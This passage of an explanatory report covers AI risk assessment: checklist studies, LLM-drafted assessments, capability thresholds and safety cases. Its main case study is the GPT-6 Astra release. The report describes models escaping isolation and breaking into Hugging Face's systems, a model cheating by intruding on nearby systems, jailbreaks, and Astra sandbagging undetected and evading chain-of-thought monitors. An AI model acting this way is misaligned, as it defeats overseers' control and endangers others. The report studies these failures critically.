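The interviews uncovered problems that a form might have missed. The company had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI. The intended users had too little say at the start, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for." The company never deployed the tool. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people in need of housing but couldn't get concrete information.

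The researchers describe the evidence from this early test as exploratory. They did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they tested the interviews much more thoroughly than the grading of outcomes. They also didn't interview anyone who needed housing. Both reviews looked back at existing work, and the company had already shut down the tagging tool.

The study doesn't show whether two reviewers would give the same system the same grade. Two researchers found "substantial agreement" when they separately sorted comments from three interview transcripts into themes, but they didn't grade an AI system. Three of the six experts warned that differences in reviewers' skill or judgment, or missing information, could cause mistakes. Before relying on such grades, an agency could have two reviewers separately assess the same ten systems and count how often they agree.

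Few organizations may volunteer for an outside review. One expert could not imagine any organization they had worked with submitting to one, partly because internal teams know the business better. The researchers suggest reviewing early, when changes are cheaper and the people who made the decisions are still there, since the housing project had already gone through three teams.

### When a language model fills in the form

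Many small organizations have no lawyer or ethics specialist to complete an assessment, so a tool that does it for them is attractive. Davvetas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *TAI Scan Tool*, built one for the EU AI Act. After a page of checkboxes, the user enters only five things:

- whether the organization is the system's provider or its deployer
- the field in which it will use the system
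- the type of AI
- the type of data
- the intended use

The program searches the Act for relevant articles and gives them to a language model, which assigns a risk level and lists the articles to read.

Davvetas and colleagues tested the tool on four scenarios, and it gave the right risk level each time. But these were easy cases based on the Act's own definitions: real-time biometric identification, the behavior of characters in a video game, and an infrastructure system assessed once from the provider's point of view and once from the deployer's. The tool rated the video game low-risk but still listed the article on the obligations of providers of high-risk systems. A small company that trusted the list could waste days on duties that don't apply to it.

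The checkboxes also stop users who correctly tick a high-risk use from continuing to the second stage, so the organizations with the most duties don't get the list of articles. The second stage might still help someone who wrongly left the box empty, if the language model detected the mistake.

Sorting a system into a legal category is a limited job, and an expert can check the result quickly. Having a model write the whole assessment would be riskier. A language model could produce plausible paragraphs on expected benefits, vulnerable applicants and human oversight from a short description of the benefits office. But it couldn't give a reliable catch rate unless somebody had measured it, and a reviewer might not notice the gap because the text is fluent.

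The time saved is also smaller than it seems. Suppose a model cuts the writing of an assessment from 40 hours to four. The 16,000 files in the office's trial would still need to be rechecked, which would take about 2,700 hours at ten minutes a file.

If a model drafted the answers, the office's staff would lose the chance to discover something while answering the questions themselves. During an interview, the leader of the drug discovery project noticed the question of who would own the formulas. A model might have raised the same issue in its draft, but somebody would have had to read that paragraph and recognize that it mattered. People who accept a chatbot's wrong answer about benefit rules may accept its wrong answer about risk just as easily. If the independent reviewer also uses a language model, that model may miss the same things as the one that wrote the draft.

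Before adopting a model that drafts assessments, an office could test whether the drafts lead teams to miss problems. It could take an old project with known problems, have some teams write the assessment themselves, give other teams a model's draft that omits two of those problems, and then count how many problems each team reports.

It is safer for staff to answer first and for the model to look for gaps afterwards. It could flag a promised monthly check that nobody has been assigned to do, or an error rate on page three that differs from the one in the trial report. The reviewer could also interview the person who is about to sign, without the document in front of her, and ask how many wrong decisions she expects in the first year and who will be harmed by them. If she can't answer, she isn't ready to accept the risk.

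## Deciding whether to release a frontier model

The company that sells software to the benefits office may have built it on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The developer of that model also had to decide whether to release it. A checklist is less suited to that decision because the developer can't list all the model's uses in advance, and the worst possible harms, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid, are too rare to turn up in a trial.

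Even a very large test can't rule out rare events. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September 2026, also covers a cheaper model, GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Sol's work on 50,319 coding tasks from inside the company and found no misbehavior at severity level 4. The true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17,000, by the same rule that gave the benefits office a limit of 1 in 100 after 300 cases. If customers gave the model a million such tasks a day (an invented figure), that rate would mean up to 60 cases of level 4 misbehavior daily.

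Some releases are also permanent. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't recall the copies. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall any attack software that people have already made with the model.

### Two lists for catastrophic risks

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which includes a question sheet on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Researchers use it to explain which hazards their own paper would reduce, whether the method depends on people being reliable, and how the work could hasten such a catastrophe, for example by making AI more capable in general. The last question is useful because it makes researchers argue against their own project. But the sheet is about research, not deployment,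 and no answer prevents publication.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organization Apollo Research wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* for deployment decisions. They sort loss of control by how severe and how hard to stop it is, from minor deviations to human extinction. Their steps cover the deployment context (the use and setting), the system's "affordances" (what it could reach and act on) and its permissions (what it may do with them).

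Suppose a water company serving 400,000 people wants an AI agent to fix faults in the software that controls its pumps.

- **Context:** Water supply is critical infrastructure, so the stakes are high. The company also has to look for failures that could spread. Hospitals and fire crews depend on its water, and a neighboring company may use the same agent.
- **Affordances:** The agent needs the fault logs and a test copy of the software. It doesn't need email or the internet, so the company removes both.
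- **Permissions:** The agent may change the test copy, but an engineer must approve any change to the real pumps.

Stix and colleagues recommend weighing the benefits and risks of wider permissions against those of reduced human oversight. The water company has 50 faults a year, and waiting for an engineer adds 40 minutes to each repair, or about 33 hours a year. Its reservoirs hold enough water for 12 hours, so customers would rarely notice the delay, but a bad change could cut off the whole region, so the company should keep the engineer involved. If the reservoirs held only 20 minutes of water, it might let the agent switch to a backup pump without waiting for an engineer, but do nothing else on its own.

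The playbook also warns that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. The company could therefore have a manager who doesn't work with the agent decide on permissions, based on delays the engineers have measured.

Stix and colleagues focused on these outside factors because researchers still understand little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. The water company can limit the agent without understanding this. But the steps depend on details such as the size of a reservoir, which the developer of a model with millions of users doesn't know. The playbook also gives no estimate of how likely loss of control is, so the company can't use it to decide how much benefit to give up to avoid losing control.

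### Capability thresholds

Developers of frontier models therefore start from what the model can do. Before release, they test for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold for one of these abilities, the developer has to add stronger safeguards. The threshold works like a veto question, except that the developer can lift the veto by adding those safeguards.

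OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two thresholds, High for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open new routes. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of a High capability before deployment. For a Critical capability, they must also do so during development, even if the company never plans to release the model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, explains how OpenAI decides whether to accept residual risk. The company considers the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are adequate, then adds a safety margin. If the residual risk is too high, it doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. If it is acceptable, the company records why, including foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. A regulator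 or auditor could use those conditions to judge when OpenAI should reopen the decision.

Some risks have no working threshold. For harmful manipulation, such as influencing elections, OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but it means the release decision relies on detecting the harm after it has begun.

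Other developers' policies share much of this structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organization METR, lists conditions for halting development, thorough testing of capabilities, and internal and external oversight among the shared elements. The policies differ more on who decides and which factors besides risk they consider.

At OpenAI, a group of internal leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The test for accepting residual risk doesn't include benefit, so a product can't get past a threshold because it is profitable. But leadership can consider benefit when it judges how much safeguarding is "sufficient."

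Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic issues one every three to six months, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by the blogger thezvi. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the reports include the company's reasons for going ahead, and that Anthropic can use them to say industry-wide risk is too high even as it proceeds.

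Anthropic may also base a decision partly on marginal risk, which is the risk its model adds to what other developers' models already create. If it does, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Marginal risk uses other developers' models as a baseline, but it doesn't measure benefits. It can also make a dangerous model look acceptable because the alternatives are just as dangerous.

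Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels." Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one needs a safety case review before external release, and the company's own governance bodies decide whether the case is adequate. All three companies therefore make the final decision internally.

### How a safety case differs from a list of answers

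A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as "criminals can't use this model to break into hospitals," and divides it into smaller claims until each one can be supported directly by evidence. A reviewer can then challenge any step in the argument. The answers on a checklist, by contrast, can all be true without together showing that the system is safe enough.

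Two of the safeguards on Astra, the model in OpenAI's system card, would be marked "yes" on a checklist. The model refused 91.5% of the time when OpenAI tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Separate classifiers, which are programs that detect harmful content, check what gets through.

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers miss 10% of the harmful answers that reach them. If that rate is the same for every kind of attack, 0.85% of attempts succeed, and an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 57% chance of at least one success. If the classifiers instead miss every request that fools the model, 8.5% of attempts succeed, and the same attacker is almost certain to get through. A safety case therefore has to show how often the two safeguards fail together and what stops an attacker from making 100 attempts. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately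 from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, and it can restrict or ban suspicious accounts. The 91.5% figure comes from attacks designed to beat earlier models, so it doesn't describe ordinary use.

OpenAI doesn't yet claim to meet this standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star." OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. It also acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is difficult to foresee.

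### From research to staff use to release

Harm can occur before a model reaches any customer. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated November 18, 2026, the company set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life. Before a model moves to the next stage, it must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the stages:

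| Stage | Use of the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and tests in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees' real work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | Use by individuals and organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. OpenAI doesn't rely on alignment alone during research, because the model may not have finished its safety training. The risk rises greatly when staff start using the model, because it can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before allowing staff use, OpenAI tests the model's behavior, partly by replaying records of past coding work. Before public release, it runs more tests and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

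These reviews improve on a single decision at launch because the evidence from one stage informs the next. Some of the published figures still need careful reading. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but this covers only the last part of the time from escape to shutdown, which is the outcome to measure. On September 20, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. The monitoring system took up to 15 minutes to detect this, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and the job stopped two and a half hours after that.

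### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published much of its reasoning about Astra as it went along. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold, and it released Astra two days later.

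The system card contains these questions, in effect, with the evidence for each:

| Question | Main evidence | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra attack well-protected systems without human help? | Working attacks on a browser and an operating system | Critical |
| Can it help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat? | Above the guideline score on three of four tests | High, as a precaution |
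| Can it help an expert create a new one? | Below the guideline score on all four current tests | Not Critical |
| Can it greatly speed up AI research? | Solved 78% of a set of real research bugs, below the guideline score | Not High |
| Do the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk? | Tests of refusals, behavior and monitoring | Yes, for release |

#### Has it crossed the threshold?

A model is at the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

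Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and exploited a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and the model also found two previously unknown flaws during testing.

The most important evidence came from tests in which experts gave Astra a target but no further ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, but the version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official version took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

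Irregular, an outside security company, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes, because one working attack proves that the ability exists, while a failed attempt may mean only that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability. Still, success against two targets is not obviously "many," so OpenAI seems to have read its threshold cautiously.

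The results of the biological tests can depend heavily on how refusals are scored. Astra scored 63% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge, well below the guideline of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of them. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. Counting refusals this way is sensible for a safety test, because a refusal may hide an ability that somebody could unlock. The guidelines for the most dangerous biological abilities are less certain. OpenAI found them difficult to set and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

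#### Are the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI considered whether Astra could cause a severe cyber incident, either by following a malicious user's directions or by acting without authorization.

The 91.5% refusal rate against malicious users compares with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company added protections against them. The nonprofit SecureBio found that the protected model refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99% to 95.3%, so some of the extra safety made the model less useful to legitimate users.

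To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave the models very difficult tasks and left them a way to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never tried it. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings.

Other evidence weighed against release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and Astra is better at controlling what appears there. When instructed to perform badly on purpose, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. These tests don't show that Astra tends to do this without instruction, but they weaken the evidence from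 monitoring, one of the safeguards that OpenAI counted in favor of release. The monitor that checks customers' use also runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

#### What did OpenAI allow?

The Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary instead of the full report, which contains details that could help attackers.

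Permission to release Astra was conditional. The model went first to a limited set of organizations and was due to reach paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Approved security workers can apply for a less restricted version called Daybreak Blue. The standard version completes 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, while Daybreak Blue completes 92%. Defenders use these demonstrations to see which flaws are urgent. OpenAI therefore made separate decisions about two versions of one model, much as the benefits office might approve a model only for simple applications.

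The main argument for the release's benefits appears in a separate OpenAI policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. It describes a "defender's window," a brief period in which defenders can use advanced AI to fix flaws before the same ability spreads widely among attackers. The argument is plausible, and OpenAI reported the flaws Astra found to the software's maintainers. But the company could have made the argument easier to check by estimating how many flaws defenders would fix, how quickly, and how many they would have fixed with existing models. The obvious baseline is a release to security teams alone, which would give defenders much of the benefit with fewer chances for misuse, but would deny everyone else a more capable model for ordinary work.

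### Critics and developers

Critics object that the company selling the model also writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is good enough. "Sufficiently minimize" has no number attached, so an outsider can't show that OpenAI broke the rule. OpenAI can also change its rules. It once committed not to release a model with more than a "medium risk," but replaced that rule in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported. The old limit applied to risk after safeguards, so Astra would not necessarily have failed it, but OpenAI would have had to defend a specific rating. By August 2026 the company was revising the framework again, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), while using the existing one to assess Astra.

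*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers do their risk management before the final training run, when it is less of a burden. OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level only 27 days before releasing it. By then the company had a model it wanted to sell, and its safety staff had little time to strengthen and test protections for a level that no earlier model had reached.

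Developers have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, so rigid rules may block harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Some safety experts praised OpenAI's 2025 changes for making the risk categories clearer. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The Astra documents also show that a threshold can affect a company's behavior, since OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and restricted its most dangerous uses.

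A developer that withholds a model while its rivals release similar ones may give up the benefits and prevent little harm. But each company can use that argument to justify its own release, and together they can create a risk that none of them would have accepted alone. No company's checklist can solve this problem, because solving it requires an agreement between companies or a rule that binds them all.

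### Outside checks

Some outside checks have already begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and it approves the company's choice of reviewers.

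An outside auditor with enough access could compare OpenAI's internal report on Astra's safeguards with the public summary, rerun some of the tests, and check whether the company followed its own framework. That would address part of the complaint about self-assessment, but it could establish that the framework's limits are strict enough only if the auditor also had authority to judge them. An annual audit could also come months too late for a model that goes from first warning to release in 27 days. Stopping such a release would require a check before launch, and OpenAI itself has called for stronger public institutions that can test models before deployment.

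## What experiments show about the effect of checklists

A second trial, an outside reviewer or an independent audit can check the answers on a form. Whether the form itself does any good is a separate matter. If the benefits office used a checklist before buying its model, researchers could look for an effect on:

- usability, or how easily staff complete the list
- awareness, or whether they think of harms they would otherwise have missed
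- the recommendation, or how well they argue for or against the model
- the decision, or whether the head of the office makes a better choice
- harm, or whether fewer applicants get a wrong decision

Experiments on AI checklists have mostly covered the first three, while surgeons have tested theirs against deaths.

### Easy to use, or effective?

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) analyzed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools, including checklists, fairness software and templates for documenting data. Most of the evaluations were small usability studies. Few addressed effectiveness, which the paper defines as the extent to which someone can establish a causal link between using a tool and its intended result.

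A checklist can be pleasant to fill in without being useful. Berman and colleagues cite an older warning about a "usability trap" in software research, where people run usability experiments, even flawed ones, because they need one to get published. They recommend learning from education, where a US government clearinghouse judges the quality of studies on what works in schools. They looked only at public documents, so companies may have run better tests in private, but an agency choosing a checklist can't consult those tests.

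A narrower search two years later had a similar result. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, found eight studies of AI tools that help people assess impacts. All the tools served individuals, although teams usually do the assessment. The practical guides organizations already use rarely included a systematic test.

### Awareness and concern

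Johnson and Heidari ran an early test of awareness in a classroom. In one 80-minute session in March 2023, teams of three or four students completed Microsoft's template, Canada's questionnaire or a form from the US Chief Information Officers Council for an imaginary product, a realistic video chatbot meant either for any purpose or for job interviews. Before and after the exercise, each of the 38 students chose the most urgent of seven values, such as fairness or safety, and rated their concern about generative AI from 1 to 5.

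Half of the students changed their choice of most urgent value. Average concern rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. The researchers ran no significance tests because the sample was small. Of the 19 students whose concern changed, 15 became more concerned. If increases and decreases had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the students answered independently, and they had just spent the session talking to their teammates. Every team used a form, so the discussion alone may have raised their concern.

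The differences between forms are better evidence. Five students who used Microsoft's template listed stereotyping among their top concerns afterwards, and nobody who used another form did. Every team had a discussion, but only Microsoft's template explicitly prompted students to consider stereotyping. As with the question about children, the form seems to have directed students' attention, so what it leaves out matters too.

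One student pointed out that Canada's questions on safeguards covered whether a procedure existed but set no standard for its contents. Another found the points confusing and wanted to see which other answers would lower the score. Such a feature could help a team find a useful safeguard, but a team could also use it to choose answers just because they lower the score.

More concern is an improvement only if it rises more for dangerous systems than for harmless ones. Ratings of generative AI in general can't show whether it does. A later experiment by Govers and colleagues left people feeling less concerned. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donor kidneys, and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams could ask a language model for hints, examples of real incidents and help grouping their ideas.

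Teams with AI help produced 242 ideas for the chatbot, compared with 163 from teams without it, and raters found the AI-assisted ideas more plausible. Participants with AI help were also less anxious and more comfortable recommending the chatbot (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97 without AI). For the kidney system, comfort was about the same with AI (2.58) as without it (2.63), and the quality of the ideas improved little.

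Only three teams with AI and three without it assessed the chatbot, so one unusually productive team could account for much of the difference. The extra comfort is also a mixed result, because one participant became more confident after the exercise showed how hard developers try to reduce risks, even though the teams had only thought of safeguards. The benefits office could reassure itself in the same way by filling in a "mitigations" column with safeguards that nobody has built.

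### A better-argued recommendation

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, tested whether a short card works better than a full report for informing readers of a completed assessment. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each read a card about one supermarket system and a report about another. One system recognized customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read license plates in the car park. After reading each one, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system.

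| Result | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the report (out of 5) | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with the card (out of 5) | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Average time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Average time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Share who preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

This is strong evidence that the card helps people write a better-argued email in less time. The differences in quality are large, and the two graders didn't know which document each writer had used. But the graders belonged to the team that designed the card, and they gave credit for discussing risks and safeguards, which the card sets out side by side.

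Participants in the experiment decided for themselves whether to support a system, and neither choice counted as correct. Emails in favor earned almost exactly the same average grade as emails against, and two people could give opposite advice about the facial-recognition checkout and both score 5. A clear memo recommending the wrong choice may do more damage than a muddled one, because the head of the benefits office is more likely to follow it. Some participants also found the card too simple, and one developer worried that something might be missing.

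*Making the Right Thing* (2025) used a task closer to making a decision. Fifteen professionals with at least two years' experience in AI innovation assessed six ideas for AI in education, including a system for evaluating teachers and a storytelling app for children, to select those with high benefit and low risk. The researchers wanted to learn how professionals would accept or resist a formal selection process. They could not check who had chosen well because the ideas were only descriptions on cards.

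### Developers who think the form doesn't apply

People who volunteer for a study of AI ethics probably care about it already, so these experiments may overstate the effect of a form in an ordinary office. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, began by observing a technology organization that was introducing responsible-AI (RAI) templates. The governance team offered coaching and training, but the data scientists largely ignored the forms. One team filled in its templates after finishing the work, and did so only to show clients that it complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately replied that the project had none.

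The researchers then tried to get such people's attention with short stories about harm from each participant's own system. They used a language model to write the stories and selected ones that were concrete, surprising and severe. In one, software that schedules elevator repairs delays maintenance on the accessible elevator because hardly anyone uses it, and a disabled employee is trapped for hours.

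Twenty-nine practitioners completed two parts of the fairness section of Microsoft's template for their own projects. They did the first part without stories. For the second part, some saw "sticky" stories and others saw plainer ones of similar length.

| Result | Plain stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the first part, without stories | 7.5 min | 5.4 min |
| Average time on the second part, with stories | 8.3 min | 16.6 min |
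| New categories of harm in the second part | 0.31 | 1.38 |

The part without stories always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the second part. But both groups followed this order, so it doesn't explain why one improved so much more. People with the sticky stories read for longer and then named more kinds of harm.

It is less clear whether the additional harms deserved attention. The researchers chose stories for their severity and surprise, and the sticky ones were slightly less relevant than the plain ones (89% versus 98%). A vivid story about a trapped employee could lead a team to focus on a rare accident and neglect a common error. A team at the benefits office could use such stories to think of harms, then estimate how likely each one is before deciding what to fix.

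Two months later, Nahar and colleagues asked participants what they had done since the study, and nine answered. The six who had seen sticky stories described changes such as recruiting more varied people for data collection and adding safety checks. None of the three who had seen plain stories described a specific change to their own projects. Nine people's accounts of their own behavior can't establish an effect, but they are a little evidence about what people did after the study.

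### Deaths before and after a surgical checklist

None of these experiments measured how much harm checklists prevent. Surgery is the best comparison for that. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which a team goes through before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For instance, the team confirms the patient's identity and checks that the patient has had any antibiotics needed.

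*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Britain's National Health Service began a national program within weeks of publication, and in July 2010 Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues made a similar comparison across 101 hospitals in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014).

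| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but that doesn't prove the checklist had no effect. The confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real and due to the checklist, it prevented about 64 deaths in three months, which would be well worth a few minutes per operation. However, the interval makes an effect close to the halving of deaths in the eight hospitals unlikely.

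Ontario's patients had less to gain, since 61% of the procedures were outpatient and a fifth were on the eye. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the death rate among inpatients, who were at higher risk, fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, and that change was not significant either.

### Poor implementation or weak evidence?

Many critics of the Ontario study suggested that hospitals had overstated how often they used the checklist, that teams had gone through it grudgingly, and that the researchers hadn't allowed enough time for improvement. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the list in 99% or 100% of operations. A coordinator, often a nurse in the operating room, recorded whether the team had completed it, but that record can't show whether the surgeon was listening.

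There is also evidence against this explanation. Ninety-seven of the 101 hospitals introduced the checklist with an educational program or other special effort. Hospitals that adopted it early, and were presumably more enthusiastic, did no better than the rest. The dispute is hard to settle because, as *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) points out, little research describes how teams complete the list.

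The Ontario researchers defended their result in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014), arguing that the early studies had probably exaggerated the benefit. In a before-and-after comparison, anything else that improved at the same time is counted as an effect of the checklist. They also argued that the items on the list could not plausibly halve deaths, even together, and that many had been standard practice in North America for years. Critics had attacked the Ontario study's design, which the studies that found large benefits had also used.

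Urbach and colleagues also described a bias that arises because teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. A study that counts only operations with a completed checklist therefore leaves out many of the deaths. This is less of a problem for the eight-hospital study, which enrolled consecutive patients in both periods, but it may affect a later trial in Norway.

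*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, describes two randomized trials of a surgical checklist. One covered 4,475 operations at two Norwegian hospitals, where five surgical specialties started using the checklist in random order. Complications fell significantly, but the researchers excluded the 25.6% of checklist-period operations in which teams hadn't followed the list. In the other trial, 700 patients at an Indian hospital had surgery with or without the checklist. Deaths fell, but the overall complication rate didn't, and the staff knew which patients were in which group.

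Pooling the studies in meta-analyses hasn't removed these flaws. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but confidence in their results was "critically low."

The surgical checklist probably helps in some hospitals, though less than the first study suggested. Poor implementation may well be part of the reason, but supporters need to define good implementation before they see the results. Otherwise they can blame any failure on poor implementation. Many users will be busy and reluctant, so a government considering a mandate also needs to know what happens when such people use the list.

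### Better practice without less harm

A much larger trial in childbirth avoided most of these problems. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* describes the trial, which enrolled 157,689 women at 60 matched pairs of health facilities in Uttar Pradesh. In each pair, researchers randomly chose one facility to receive the checklist and eight months of coaching.

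The program changed what staff did. After two months, birth attendants carried out 73% of 18 essential practices in the facilities with the checklist and 42% in those without it. After 12 months, when the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. But the rate of deaths and serious maternal complications was practically the same, at 15.1% with the checklist and 15.3% without it.

*Does adherence to evidence-based practices during childbirth prevent perinatal mortality?*, a later analysis of 3,274 births from the trial, found that each additional practice was associated with 18% lower odds that the baby would die. If the practices had caused that whole difference, even the smaller gap at 12 months, about three extra practices per birth, would have cut the odds of death by almost half. But the trial found no reduction in these deaths.

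Much of the link therefore probably has another cause. Attendants may skip steps when a birth is already going wrong, and well-run facilities may follow more steps and also lose fewer babies for other reasons. Results varied widely between facilities, so in *Unpacking the null*, Delaney, Miller and colleagues (2019) looked for such explanations among 30 facility characteristics.

Studies that compare organizations' use of AI checklists have the same problem. Careful organizations may both fill in their forms well and choose better systems, so thorough forms would be associated with good results even if the forms did nothing. Compliance with a mandate, which some US agencies reported after the April 2026 deadline, would not show that checklists work either. In Uttar Pradesh, a large improvement in practice made no measurable difference to harm.

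### Where the comparison with AI fails

The surgical checklist mostly confirms steps that the team already knows it should take, such as checking a patient's wristband, which a nurse can do in seconds. Only some items on an AI checklist are like this, such as "Can staff switch the system off?" Questions about who could be harmed, or whether the benefits outweigh the risks, have no agreed answer.

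Surgical teams also use their checklist after the surgeon and patient have decided to operate, so it makes the operation safer but doesn't help them decide whether the patient needs it. An AI checklist is supposed to inform the decision whether to deploy a system.

Feedback on AI systems is also slower. A hospital performs thousands of operations a year and knows within 30 days which patients died, while a benefits office may choose one model in five years and may never have a record of a family it wrongly refuses. The people who complete the AI form may also want the project to go ahead, whereas a surgical team has little to gain from the errors its checklist is meant to prevent.

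These differences make an AI checklist harder to test, but not all of them suggest it will do less good. Hospitals in Ontario already did much of what was on their checklist, but a benefits office that has never measured its catch rate could learn something decisive from being asked about it.

### A trial of deployment decisions

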